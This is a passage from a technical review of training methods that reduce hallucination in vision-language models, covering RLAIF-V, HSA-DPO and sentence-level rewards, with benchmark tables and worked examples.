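Muffin and InstructBLIP are long outdated, and neither result shows how much human corrections would help a current model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to training on corrected answers, arguing that DPO learns poorly from answers the model would almost never write. If the probability of the correct "10:10" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while that of "11:20" stays the same, the plain DPO loss with β = 0.5 falls from 0.69 to about 0.03. Training on this pair then nearly stops, although the model still hardly ever writes the right time.

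Dense DPO should suffer less from this problem. In the clock example, dividing by N would leave the loss at about 0.47, so the pair would still affect training. But a model that cannot read clocks may learn to write "10:10" without learning to read the time. Yu and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale when they fine-tuned a model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V. The model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but 75.3% of its MHumanEval answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% for RLHF-V. They attribute this to the descriptions containing more detail than the model could see.

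Yang and colleagues fine-tune the policy on the corrected answers before starting DPO. They keep RLHF-V's small edits and give more weight to the wrong sentences, but GPT-4V makes the corrections instead of people. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) also automates correction. Its models check objects, attributes and relations, and choose replacements for false details from a fixed vocabulary.

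In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mainly used human segment feedback to test how well models detect errors. Wang and colleagues locate each error as RLHF-V does, by comparing the original text with a corrected version. For *ZINA* (2025), annotators click on the wrong words and choose one of six error types. Saito and colleagues combine labels from crowd workers with a review stage. In some tests, the expected answer reflects disagreement among annotators. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), for example, prompts a model to estimate how likely three annotators are to agree that a passage is false.

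Test data also becomes outdated, because newer models make different mistakes. Mickus and colleagues therefore included 1,600 answers with errors invented by people. A quarter of these were written from scratch, and the rest were translations. They tested ten models as judges, and the judges' performance on these answers correlated with their performance on real model answers at 0.71 to 0.92, depending on which model had written the real answers.

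## Preference pairs built from claim-by-claim AI labels

RLAIF-V replaces the human annotators with a second vision-language model, which can label new answers whenever the policy changes. Yu and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Some results changed between versions of the paper, and the latest figures are from October 2025.

### From samples to pairs

The policy first generates several answers to the same prompt about the same image. The decoding settings stay fixed and only the random seed changes. Yu and colleagues took their images and prompts from seven public datasets, which include everyday photographs, film frames and landmarks. The prompts include short questions and requests for long descriptions.

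The small language model Llama 3 8B then splits each answer into claims and rewrites each claim as a yes/no question. It learned both tasks from examples written by a larger model of the same family. The splitting prompt excludes opinions, as FaithScore's procedure does. The question prompt requires the model to keep any negation, which looks risky because the answers can be ambiguous. "The stove is not lit" becomes "Is the stove not lit?", and a judge could answer either "yes" or "no" to mean that it is not lit.

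The judge receives the image and one question at a time. A claim counts as rejected if the judge gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". For an answer y with claims c_1 to c_m, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[p_{\mathrm{no}}(c_i) > p_{\mathrm{yes}}(c_i)\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the policy has written two descriptions of the kitchen photograph, which shows one pan, a clock at 10:10 and no cat:

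- **A:** "A woman in a red apron stands at a stove. Two pans are on it, and a clock on the wall reads 11:20. A cat sleeps under the table."
- **B:** "A woman wearing a red apron is standing at a stove with one pan on it. There is a table in the room, and a clock on the wall reads 11:20."

Each description splits into seven claims. Three are false in A, and one is false in B. Both descriptions correctly mention the woman, her apron, her place at the stove and the clock on the wall, and the judge accepts these four claims. The table shows made-up probabilities for the other three claims in each.

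| Question | Appears in | "Yes" | "No" | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two pans on the stove? | A | 0.38 | 0.58 | rejected | false |
| Is there a cat sleeping under the table? | A | 0.04 | 0.95 | rejected | false |
| Is there one pan on the stove? | B | 0.71 | 0.26 | accepted | true |
| Is there a table in the room? | B | 0.98 | 0.01 | accepted | true |
| Does the clock read 11:20? | A and B | 0.55 | 0.41 | accepted | false |

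A scores −2 and B scores 0, so B becomes the preferred answer. The judge misread the clock, but this does not affect the order because both descriptions give the same wrong time. If B had given the right time, the judge would probably have rejected it and B would have scored −1.

Any two answers with different scores can form a pair. For example, four descriptions with scores of −3, −2, −2 and −1 allow five pairs. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a pair with scores of 0 and −1 counts as much as one with 0 and −6. Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per prompt to save computation, and report that this makes the results only slightly worse. They also drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. They then train the policy on the remaining pairs using DPO with β set to 0.1.

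After each round, the updated policy answers another 4,000 prompts and the process repeats. Old pairs become less useful as the policy changes. Once the policy has stopped inventing cats, a pair about an invented cat teaches it little, but its new descriptions may still differ in how many pans they mention. Four rounds produce at most 32,000 pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs and training took 6.

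Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of rejected claims instead of their number. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when answers were scored by number. After training, 53.4% of answers on MHumanEval contained a false statement, compared with 41.8% for scoring by number. Scoring by share probably did worse because it favors padding. An answer with two false claims out of ten beats one with one false claim out of four, despite having more errors.

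### Why the sampling conditions matter

Unlike the two answers in an RLHF-V pair, A and B differ in wording almost throughout, and most of these differences are unrelated to accuracy. In RLHF-V's decomposition, they are noise. The pair should contain little shallow bias, though, because the same model wrote both answers under the same conditions, and neither "stands" nor "is standing" is typical of the more accurate answers. Over thousands of pairs, the differences in wording should mostly cancel out while the differences in accuracy add up. Yu and colleagues call this strategy "deconfounded". It needs many more pairs than the 1,400 corrections in RLHF-V, but a model can produce them without human labour.

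To test the idea, they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B in three ways, using the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original answer by another model | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Policy's own sample | Policy's own sample | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human correction | Policy's own sample | 25.7% | 73.3% |

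The human corrections were more accurate, but using them as the preferred answers made the results much worse. Training on the mixed pairs did not raise the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions above its original 73.5%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial differences between the two kinds of text.

The experiment changes more than the style, however. The corrected answers originally came from other models, so they probably contain details and phrasings that LLaVA 1.5 would almost never produce. DPO may learn poorly from such answers, as Yang and colleagues argue. The experiment also does not show how much harm a smaller difference would do, such as the difference between answers sampled from the same model with different prompts. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment supports taking both answers from the current policy.

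Because RLAIF-V uses only the policy's own answers, it can make the policy's better answers more frequent but has no direct way to teach it to recognize something new. A human annotator can write "10:10" even if the policy never does, but RLAIF-V can use the correct time only if the policy writes it. If the policy reads the clock correctly once in ten attempts, ten samples have a 65% chance of including the right time. If it never reads the clock correctly, the best available answer is one that leaves the time out.

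### Agreement on pairs

The central experiment tests whether splitting answers into claims makes the judge's preferences more accurate. The judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, checked separate claims in one version and scored each answer as a whole in the other. Yu and colleagues also tried a smaller judge, OmniLMM 12B, and compared the results with VL-Feedback, a dataset of preferences from GPT-4V. They asked people whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the other, and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on each set of pairs.

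| Source of the pairs | Human agreement | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34B judge, separate claims | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| 34B judge, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 12B judge, separate claims | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V (VL-Feedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| No training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |

Training on the whole-answer scores barely helped, although the same judge produced good training data when it checked claims separately. Claim-by-claim labels from a 12-billion-parameter judge also worked far better than whole-answer scores from the 34-billion-parameter judge, so the labeling method mattered more than the judge's size for this task.

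The two versions differed in more than splitting. The prompt for whole answers listed several criteria and asked about helpfulness as well as accuracy, so the judge may have preferred some answers because they were more useful. The judge also had to write down a score for whole answers, while the claim-based version used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A fairer test would ask the judge to compare only the number of false statements in whole answers.

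The agreement figures are also less precise than they look. A pair counts as agreement if people find the two answers equally good, so a judge that guesses would score more than 50%. If people considered a third of the pairs ties, guessing would yield 66.7%. All the percentages for RLAIF-V's variants are whole thirtieths (29, 20, 27 and, for the share of rejected claims, 25 out of 30), which suggests that people read 30 pairs per variant, or a small multiple of 30. With 30 pairs, the difference between the larger and smaller judge would be two pairs. The difference between separate claims and whole answers would be nine pairs, which is less likely to be due to chance, and the training results differ in the same direction.

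The 96.7% figure measures agreement on pairs, not the judge's accuracy on claims. A judge can make many mistakes about individual claims, like the one about the clock in the kitchen example, and still rank two answers correctly. Suppose a judge rejects only 60% of false claims and also rejects 5% of true ones, and that its errors are independent. On pairs like A and B, which have three and one false claims out of seven, it would give the two answers different scores 79% of the time and prefer the better answer in 89% of those cases.

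Preferences that people agree with more often do not always make better training data. People agreed with GPT-4V's preferences in VL-Feedback slightly more often than with those of the 12-billion-parameter judge, but training on GPT-4V's preferences worked less well on Object HalBench. One likely reason is that VL-Feedback compares answers from different models, whose styles differ.

### Results with a larger judge and with self-judging

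Yu and colleagues trained two models with the full method. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, the labels came from LLaVA-NeXT 34B. OmniLMM 12B was trained using its own labels, to test how well the method works when no stronger model is available.

| Measure (%) | LLaVA 1.5 7B | After RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | After RLAIF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 54.5 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
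| Object HalBench, false object mentions | 27.8 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, answers with any false statement | 67.1 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| RefoMB, wins on trustworthiness | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| RefoMB, wins overall | 16.2 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 28.3 | 50.0 |

Object errors fell by about four fifths in both models, but errors of all types fell by only about a third. On MHumanEval, the number of answers with a false statement fell from 98 to 65 out of 146 for the smaller model, and from 77 to 52 for the larger one. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, had 67 such answers, so the claim that RLAIF-V is more trustworthy than GPT-4V depends mainly on the larger model's result.

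The 7-billion-parameter model ended up more accurate than its judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, which had a false object in 12.6% of its Object HalBench answers and a false statement in 53.4% of its MHumanEval answers. The smaller model can surpass its judge because it is trained only on the judge's answers to short questions, not on its descriptions. A model that invents a cat at the end of a long description may well answer correctly when asked directly about the cat.

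The same reasoning explains how OmniLMM could learn from itself. Its verdicts contain information that its descriptions do not use. But if it misreads the clock both when describing and when judging, its verdict will confirm the error, so self-judging probably works best on errors that come from the language prior and worst on those that come from poor vision. OmniLMM improved more on false objects than on false statements in general, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The judge's quality still matters, since the earlier experiment with LLaVA 1.5 gave clearly worse results when OmniLMM judged the answers than when the 34-billion-parameter judge did.

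### Were the models still helpful?

MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions on subjects including perception, science and mathematics. Both models improved slightly on it, so the training did not noticeably damage their general abilities. However, multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can write a useful description.

RefoMB, which Yu and colleagues built for the paper, tests free-form answers. GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a detailed description of the image that people have checked and extended. It decides which answer has fewer hallucinations and which is better overall. Because GPT-4V is the baseline, its own win rate is 50% by definition. A human annotator checked 100 comparisons and agreed with 96 of GPT-4's decisions.

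In comparisons on 99 prompts, RLAIF-V 12B beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness 58.1% of the time but overall only 28.3% of the time. It made fewer false statements, but its answers were usually less useful. On a separate set of 261 prompts, training raised the 12B model's overall win rate from 16.5% to 25.9%, but the smaller model's only from 15.5% to 18.2%. Training made both models somewhat more helpful, but it improved their accuracy much more.

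Omissions may be part of the reason. In an independent test, *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions were slightly longer after training but mentioned only 68.4% of the objects labelled in the images, down from 80.5%. Balancing answer length, as Yu and colleagues did, evidently does not prevent a model from mentioning fewer objects.

### Reusing the pairs for other models

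The preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in other models, including two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and two early MiniCPM-V models. Some of these improved more than OmniLMM did. This seems to conflict with the finding that RLHF-V's corrections of other models' answers helped LLaVA 1.5 relatively little.

The kinds of errors each model makes may explain this. Across the eight categories of MMHal-Bench, OmniLMM's scores correlated at 0.81 with LLaVA 1.5's, unlike those of the models that wrote most of the RLHF-V answers. Pairs may therefore transfer best between models with similar weaknesses. Both answers in an OmniLMM pair also come from the same model, so even a different model trained on the pair does not learn a difference in style.

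Adding human corrections from RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's data reduced false objects further than RLAIF-V's data alone. So did adding preference pairs from HA-DPO, which generates feedback with fixed rules.

### Choosing among answers with the trained model's own score

A model trained with DPO can also score answers, because the ratio of its probability for an answer to the frozen model's indicates how much the training favors that answer. Yu and colleagues use this ratio to choose the best of N samples. For an answer with T tokens, the score is

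$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t. The score compares the two models because a probability on its own mostly shows how predictable a text is. For example, both models may give a high probability to "There is a table in the room" because it is a likely sentence in any kitchen description. But if training has made a sentence about a cat less likely, the ratio falls below 1 and lowers the score.

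Without the division by T, the score tends to favor short answers. Suppose the logarithm averages −0.02 per token for two descriptions with 50 and 100 tokens. Their sums are −1 and −2, so the shorter one scores higher, although training has changed both equally per token. Yu and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter model to choose among 64 answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B. The answers with the highest sums were 7.7 words shorter than an average sample, while those with the highest averages per token were 3.9 words longer.

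The share of MHumanEval answers containing a false statement fell from 44.5% to 39.7% for RLAIF-V 7B with 32 samples, and from 35.6% to 29.5% for RLAIF-V 12B with 16 samples. The larger model's object error rate stayed at 4.5%, so its improvement was in other kinds of errors or tasks. RLAIF-V 12B's score also helped Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model not involved in the training, and worked better than choosing the most probable answer.

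After training, this selection needs no claims or judge, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer, because the policy has to write 16 or 32 descriptions and both the trained and the frozen model have to score them. That could make sense for producing training captions, where accuracy matters more than speed, but it makes less sense for a chatbot.

### Cheaper pairs

Much of the work in RLAIF-V goes into checking every claim, and later methods have tried to avoid this. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) kept RLAIF-V's prompts and preferred answers but replaced each rejected answer, which RLAIF-V had chosen through claim checks, with a single continuation generated by the model. The trained model had a false object in 7.6% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 7.3% for the version trained on RLAIF-V's pairs, so careful selection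 of the rejected answer seems to add little on this benchmark. But the preferred answers still came from RLAIF-V, so the comparison does not show that training can work without any claim checks.

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) also extracts questions from a model's answers, but ranks the answers by how consistent the model is with itself, so it doesn't need a larger judge such as LLaVA-NeXT 34B. However, false objects that recur across the model's answers would look reliable by this standard.

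Object HalBench no longer distinguishes well between such methods. In *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), a model with only 2 billion parameters described an object that wasn't in the image in 1.6% of its answers.

### Released models trained with RLAIF-V

The clearest examples of models trained this way are in the MiniCPM series of small open models, from the group that developed RLAIF-V. The group used the method as early as 2024. According to *MiniCPM-V* (2024), MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had a false object in 10.3% of its Object HalBench answers.

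*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) describes the same procedure for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The team extended it to video, where they consider hallucination especially common. They also used the claim checks earlier in training, to filter long worked solutions before the model learned from them.

MiniCPM-V 4.5 had a false object in 9.3% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 11.3% (InternVL3 8B) to 17.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) for four other open models. On MMHal-Bench, its hallucination rate was 19.4%, compared with 22.9% to 38.2% for the same four. The team attributes the advantage to the RLAIF-V stage, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. MiniCPM-V 4.5 was also tested in a mode that reasons before answering, while most of the others were not. Comparing the same model with and without the RLAIF-V stage would provide much stronger evidence.

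In 2026, the series added a 9-billion-parameter model that can watch, listen and speak at the same time. RLAIF-V was the final step of its training, after reinforcement learning with GRPO for reasoning and following instructions. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) reports that what the model learned from still images also reduced hallucination when it responded to live video. The model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 24.3%, compared with 23.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.9% for Qwen3-VL 8B.

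It is less clear whether the newest models in the series use the method. The model card for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6*, released in May 2026, lists RLAIF-V among the team's other projects but not as part of the model's training. MiniCPM-V 4.7 followed in October. Its announcement, covered in IT之家's *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型 MiniCPM-V 4.7*, discusses speed, memory use and overall benchmark scores, but not hallucination.

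## Finding, rewriting and grading errors sentence by sentence

RLAIF-V can only select from the policy's own answers, and human corrections are expensive to repeat for every new model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025), Xiao, He and colleagues had models write the corrections instead. Their method, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), also grades how serious each error is and uses the grades in training.

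A proprietary model first labels the errors in several thousand answers. A smaller open model, the detector, learns to produce the same kind of labels. Another open model then rewrites new descriptions to remove the errors the detector finds. Each original and its rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

The labels cost less than $600, while the 10,000 human preferences collected for LLaVA-RLHF cost $3,000. Once trained, the detector can check any number of descriptions without further calls to the proprietary model. HSA-DPO is a small example of one approach to what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising more AI output than people can check. In this approach, a limited amount of expensive feedback is used to train a cheaper model that supervises the rest.

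### Labels from a model that did not see the image

The labelled data consist of 5,000 detailed descriptions and 1,000 answers to reasoning questions, all about images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people drew boxes around parts of each image and wrote a short phrase about each box. GPT-4V received the images for the reasoning questions. For the detailed descriptions, GPT-4 received only the phrases and box coordinates, as text, because Xiao and colleagues considered these more accurate than the images.

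GPT-4 therefore labels the descriptions by comparing them with human annotations, without seeing the images. If an annotator wrote "one pan on the stove", GPT-4 can tell that the kitchen description has one pan too many, but it can't check the time on the clock if nobody noted it. The prompt tells GPT-4 to mark errors only when it is very confident, yet the prompt's worked example treats "standing on a tennis court" as a major error because the woman is in a stadium, although a stadium can contain a tennis court.

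For each error, GPT-4 gives a type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity grade. A minor error (1 point) hardly affects the overall picture, a moderate one (2 points) is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and a major one (3 points) changes how a reader understands the scene. Sentences without errors get 0. In the kitchen description, the sentence about the woman would get 0, the one about the pans and the clock perhaps 1, and the invented cat perhaps 3.

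### How well the detector finds errors

The detector is a version of InternVL with about 40 billion parameters. Unlike GPT-4 in the labelling step, it takes the image as input. Xiao and colleagues tested it on MHaluBench, a set of model answers about images with labels for both claims and longer segments. It rejected 83.9% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 12.3% of the true ones. Its macro F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how often its judgments are correct, was 85.5. GPT-4V scored 79.1 with two examples in its prompt, and 81.6 as part of a system with additional visual tools. On segments, the detector found more of the errors (88.6%) but rejected 22.8% of the correct segments.

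The team also labelled 150 segments of its own. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Model | False segments flagged (of 81) | Correct segments flagged (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 72 | 10 |
| GPT-4V with two examples | 80 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B with two examples | 81 | 65 |

The untrained models flagged nearly everything, which makes them useless as detectors in this setup. But the comparison favours the trained detector, because the team used the same 150 segments to choose that detector's base model and training data mix, and because the other two models' results depended heavily on the prompt.

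The detector is less strict when its training data contains a larger share of correct sentences. With equal numbers of correct and false sentences, it flagged 73 false segments and 15 correct ones. With 1.4 correct sentences for every false one, it flagged 64 false segments and 6 correct ones. The team settled on a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The detector was much worse at identifying the type of error than at detecting errors. It identified the type correctly for 92.5% of object errors, 47.3% of relationship errors and 31.8% of attribute errors.

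### What rewriting adds and what can go wrong

LLaVA-1.6 34B rewrites the description using the detector's list of errors and reasons. If a reason includes the clock's correct time, 10:10, the rewrite can use it even if the policy has never produced it. Rewriting also yields a pair from a single flawed description, while RLAIF-V needs two samples with different scores. If the rewriter leaves the correct text unchanged, the two answers match as closely as in a human correction.

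The detector's mistakes carry over into the preference pairs. As with human corrections, a false alarm does more harm than a missed error, which has little effect. If the detector wrongly flags the red apron, the rewriter may delete the colour or change it to blue, and DPO then trains the policy to prefer the worse description.

The rewriter can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.6 34B gets the colour of a boy's shirt wrong when describing a photograph. A stronger model should do better. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4V to both find and correct the errors, and report that a manual check found it accurate in 93.5% of cases.

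*Beyond Seeing* checks the HSA-DPO pairs themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini judged, for each of 8,386 released pairs and its image, whether the rewrite was clearly more accurate, kept the essential content and added no important new error. A pair passed if either model approved it. Even so, 568 pairs (6.8%) failed. When the prompt included two examples of good and bad rewrites, 1,254 (15.0%) failed. No human audited these decisions, so the true share of bad rewrites is uncertain but probably not negligible.

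LLaVA 1.5 7B then tried to repair the failed rewrites, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the repairs. It approved 244 of 473 with the plain prompt and 746 of 1,063 with the two examples. The higher approval rate may not mean the repairs were better, because the examples also changed the prompt for the final check.

A subtler problem is that a rewrite is no longer the policy's own text. Yang and colleagues looked at 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised substantially and found that ordinary DPO barely changed the probability their model gave to the revised versions. Adding a round of fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object from 23.0% to 13.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, and from 32.7% to 16.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. But DPO alone still lowered the smaller model's rate from 55.7% to 23.0%, so the model does learn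 something from rewritten pairs. This may be partly because the rejected answers still contain the policy's own mistakes.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from pairs in which the policy had written both answers. After training on these pairs, 13.7% of Object HalBench answers contained a false object. The share was 24.3% when they replaced the preferred answers with reference answers from the source datasets. A light rewrite should do less harm because it stays much closer to the policy's text than a reference answer does, but the harm depends on how much the rewriter changes. Having the same model rewrite both answers would remove the difference in style, but then neither answer would be the policy's own.

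### Severity as a weight in DPO

Severity grades can also serve as weights on rewards in reinforcement learning, but HSA-DPO builds them into the DPO loss. It averages the grades of a description's segments, weighted by their length:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,|seg_j|}{\sum_j |seg_j|}.$$

Here s_j is the grade of segment j and |seg_j| its length. The average then multiplies the term for the rejected description:

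$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \bar{s}\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The weighting is meant to make descriptions with worse errors push the policy harder. Suppose a description has five equally long sentences with grades of 3, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Its weight is the average grade, 4/5 = 0.8. Plain DPO corresponds to a weight of 1, so despite its major error, this description pushes the policy 20% less at the start of training than it would without grading. The weight does rise with severity, since a single minor error among the five sentences would give only 0.2. But long descriptions that are mostly correct rarely get a weight above 1.

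The weight also affects the words that the original and the rewrite share. In plain DPO, these words mostly cancel out. With a weight below 1, training makes them more likely, and with a weight above 1 it makes them less likely, even if they are correct. At a weight of 2, the policy would become less likely to mention the woman in the red apron, although she is in the photograph and both descriptions mention her.

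The 2024 preprint gives the range of s as 1 to 4 next to the formula but uses grades from 0 to 3 elsewhere. If 1 means "no error" in the formula, the example averages 1.8 and every description counts at least as much as in plain DPO. The shared words would then become less likely in every pair with a detected error.

Xu and colleagues use the same weighted loss but average only over the false sentences. With the grades above, the weight would be 2 for equally long sentences, however many correct ones the description contained. Their own grades instead measure how hard the error is for the policy to notice. They show the policy a false sentence and ask whether it contains a hallucination. The sentence gets 0.5 if the policy recognizes the error, 1 if the policy recognizes it only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if the policy still misses it. The grade rises further if the sentence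 contains several types of error or an object error. Mild errors still count for less than in plain DPO, but Xu and colleagues intend this.

In their ablation, plain DPO reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 47.3% to 5.6%, and the severity-weighted loss reduced it to 4.5%. Yang and colleagues weight individual sentences instead of the whole answer, which avoids penalizing correct sentences for errors elsewhere. Removing these weights and a related set for errors in reading the image raised the false-object rate from 13.0% to 17.0% for their smaller model and from 16.3% to 18.3% for the larger one. Severity weighting seems to help somewhat in both studies but accounts for a small part of the total improvement.

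### Results on LLaVA 1.5 13B

Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 13B on about 8,000 pairs, which took less than five hours on four A100 GPUs.

| Measure (%) | Untrained | Plain DPO | HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 46.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| AMBER, descriptions with a false object | 36.4 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.0 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | – | 50 | 48 |
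| POPE, F1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the pairs. On the 300 images that Object HalBench normally uses, the severity weights would account for four answers. (The paper's text reports reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER. The table implies larger ones, of 89% and 63%.)

The model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, both with plain DPO and with the weights. As with human corrections, rewrites that delete doubtful details may have taught the model to write less. But Qwen-VL-Chat lost little coverage when trained with the method on 6,000 pairs. Its coverage on AMBER fell only from 53.2% to 52.4%, while the share of its Object HalBench answers with a false object fell from 36.0% to 11.0%.

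The small gain on POPE came with more false "yes" answers. After training, LLaVA answered "yes" to 56.2% of the questions about whether an object was present, up from 43.3%. It recognized more of the objects that were there, but only 80.2% of its "yes" answers were correct, down from 91.0%. The model invented fewer objects in its descriptions, but it was no better at rejecting absent objects when asked about them directly.

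The team had GPT-4V grade the descriptions to see whether severe errors in particular had become rarer. The average severity fell from 0.80 to 0.62, but the descriptions also became 19% shorter, so part of the drop may reflect fewer claims. The comparison also leaves out plain DPO, so it does not show that the severity grades used in training made severe errors rarer.

### A second test of the same pairs

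For *Beyond Seeing*, a team at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia trained the smaller LLaVA 1.5 7B on the released pairs. Two versions used all 8,386 of them, with plain DPO or with HSA-DPO's weights. Two others used the pairs that had passed the judges' check, plus the approved repairs, and replaced the weight with a severity margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta - \lambda\,\frac{S}{3}\right)\right)\right].$$

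Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. S is the average grade of only the flagged errors, so correct sentences do not lower it. The more severe the errors, the further apart the policy has to push the two answers to reach the same loss.

| Training (all figures in %) | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER, descriptions with a false object | AMBER, coverage | POPE, F1 |
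|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00 | 35.9 | 51.7 | 84.18 |
| Plain DPO | 37.67 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 83.91 |
| Judged pairs with margin | 36.00 | 25.5 | 49.6 | 83.87 |
| Judged pairs with margin, two examples in the prompt | 40.33 | 26.9 | 50.4 | – |

Training on the pairs helped again, though much less than in the original experiment. The 7B model trained for one epoch instead of two, and the original descriptions probably came from the 13B model, so neither answer in a pair came from the 7B model. Coverage fell in every version, and none of the available POPE scores improved.

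Plain DPO and HSA-DPO used the same pairs and differed only in the weight, so comparing them is the best-controlled test of the severity grades. Their results differed by one answer on Object HalBench, assuming 300 images, and were nearly the same on AMBER.

The best result on Object HalBench, 36.0%, is harder to interpret because that version changed the selection of pairs, the repairs, the number of examples and the loss at once. The margin is unlikely to be the cause. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, even the highest severity shifts the term inside σ by only 0.05, which makes the first training step about 2.5% stronger. The version with two examples in the prompt had stricter filtering and three times as many approved repairs, yet it did worst of the four. The team trained only one base model and did not repeat any run with a different random seed, so differences of a few percentage points between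 versions could be due to chance.

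## Separate rewards for each sentence

HSA-DPO's severity weight applies to a whole description, so it affects the correct sentences as well as the false ones. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem. A single reward at the end of a 200-word description doesn't show which sentence earned it.

In basic GRPO, a penalty for the cat also applies to the correct words about the red apron. Positive advantages also apply to the whole description, so if the best kitchen description in a group has only the time wrong, GRPO makes "11:20" more likely. With a separate reward for each sentence, the penalty for the cat would not apply to the sentence about the woman, and the wrong time would lower the reward for the sentence that contains it.

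A single reward can still work, though slowly, because such mistakes average out over many descriptions. Descriptions with an invented cat will score lower on average than those without one. But suppose a description has ten sentences, each with the same independent chance of containing an error. Nine tenths of the variation in the total score then comes from the other nine sentences, and the policy needs roughly ten times as many descriptions to learn as much about any one sentence.

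### FGAIF's three reward models

FGAIF gives the policy a reward at the end of every sub-sentence, based on its labels for object, attribute and relation errors. LLaVA 1.5 checks the facts behind these labels, and Jing and Du trust it with this because checking a fact takes only a short answer. The label of a sub-sentence for error type l is

$$f^{l} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i f^{l}_{a_i}\right),$$

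where f for a single fact a_i is 1 if LLaVA rejects it and 0 otherwise, and sgn turns any positive sum into 1. If a sub-sentence contains no facts of that type, its label is 2.

Running ChatGPT and LLaVA on every new description during training would be slow, so three reward models learn to predict the labels, one for each error type. Each reads the image, the prompt and the description, and makes its prediction at the last token of each sub-sentence. Gunjal and colleagues had already trained reward models in this way in 2023, but with human labels. FGAIF's reward models learned from 3,500 COCO examples, and the policy then trained on another 14,000 with PPO. The reward at token t is

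$$r_t = -\sum_{l \in \{o,a,r\}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[t = T_i]\, w_l\, r_l^i,$$

where T_i is the last token of sub-sentence i, K is the number of sub-sentences, r_l^i is the output of the reward model for type l, and w_l is its weight. The formula leaves open what a label of 2 costs. Taken literally, it would cost twice as much as a false fact, so it presumably counts as zero.

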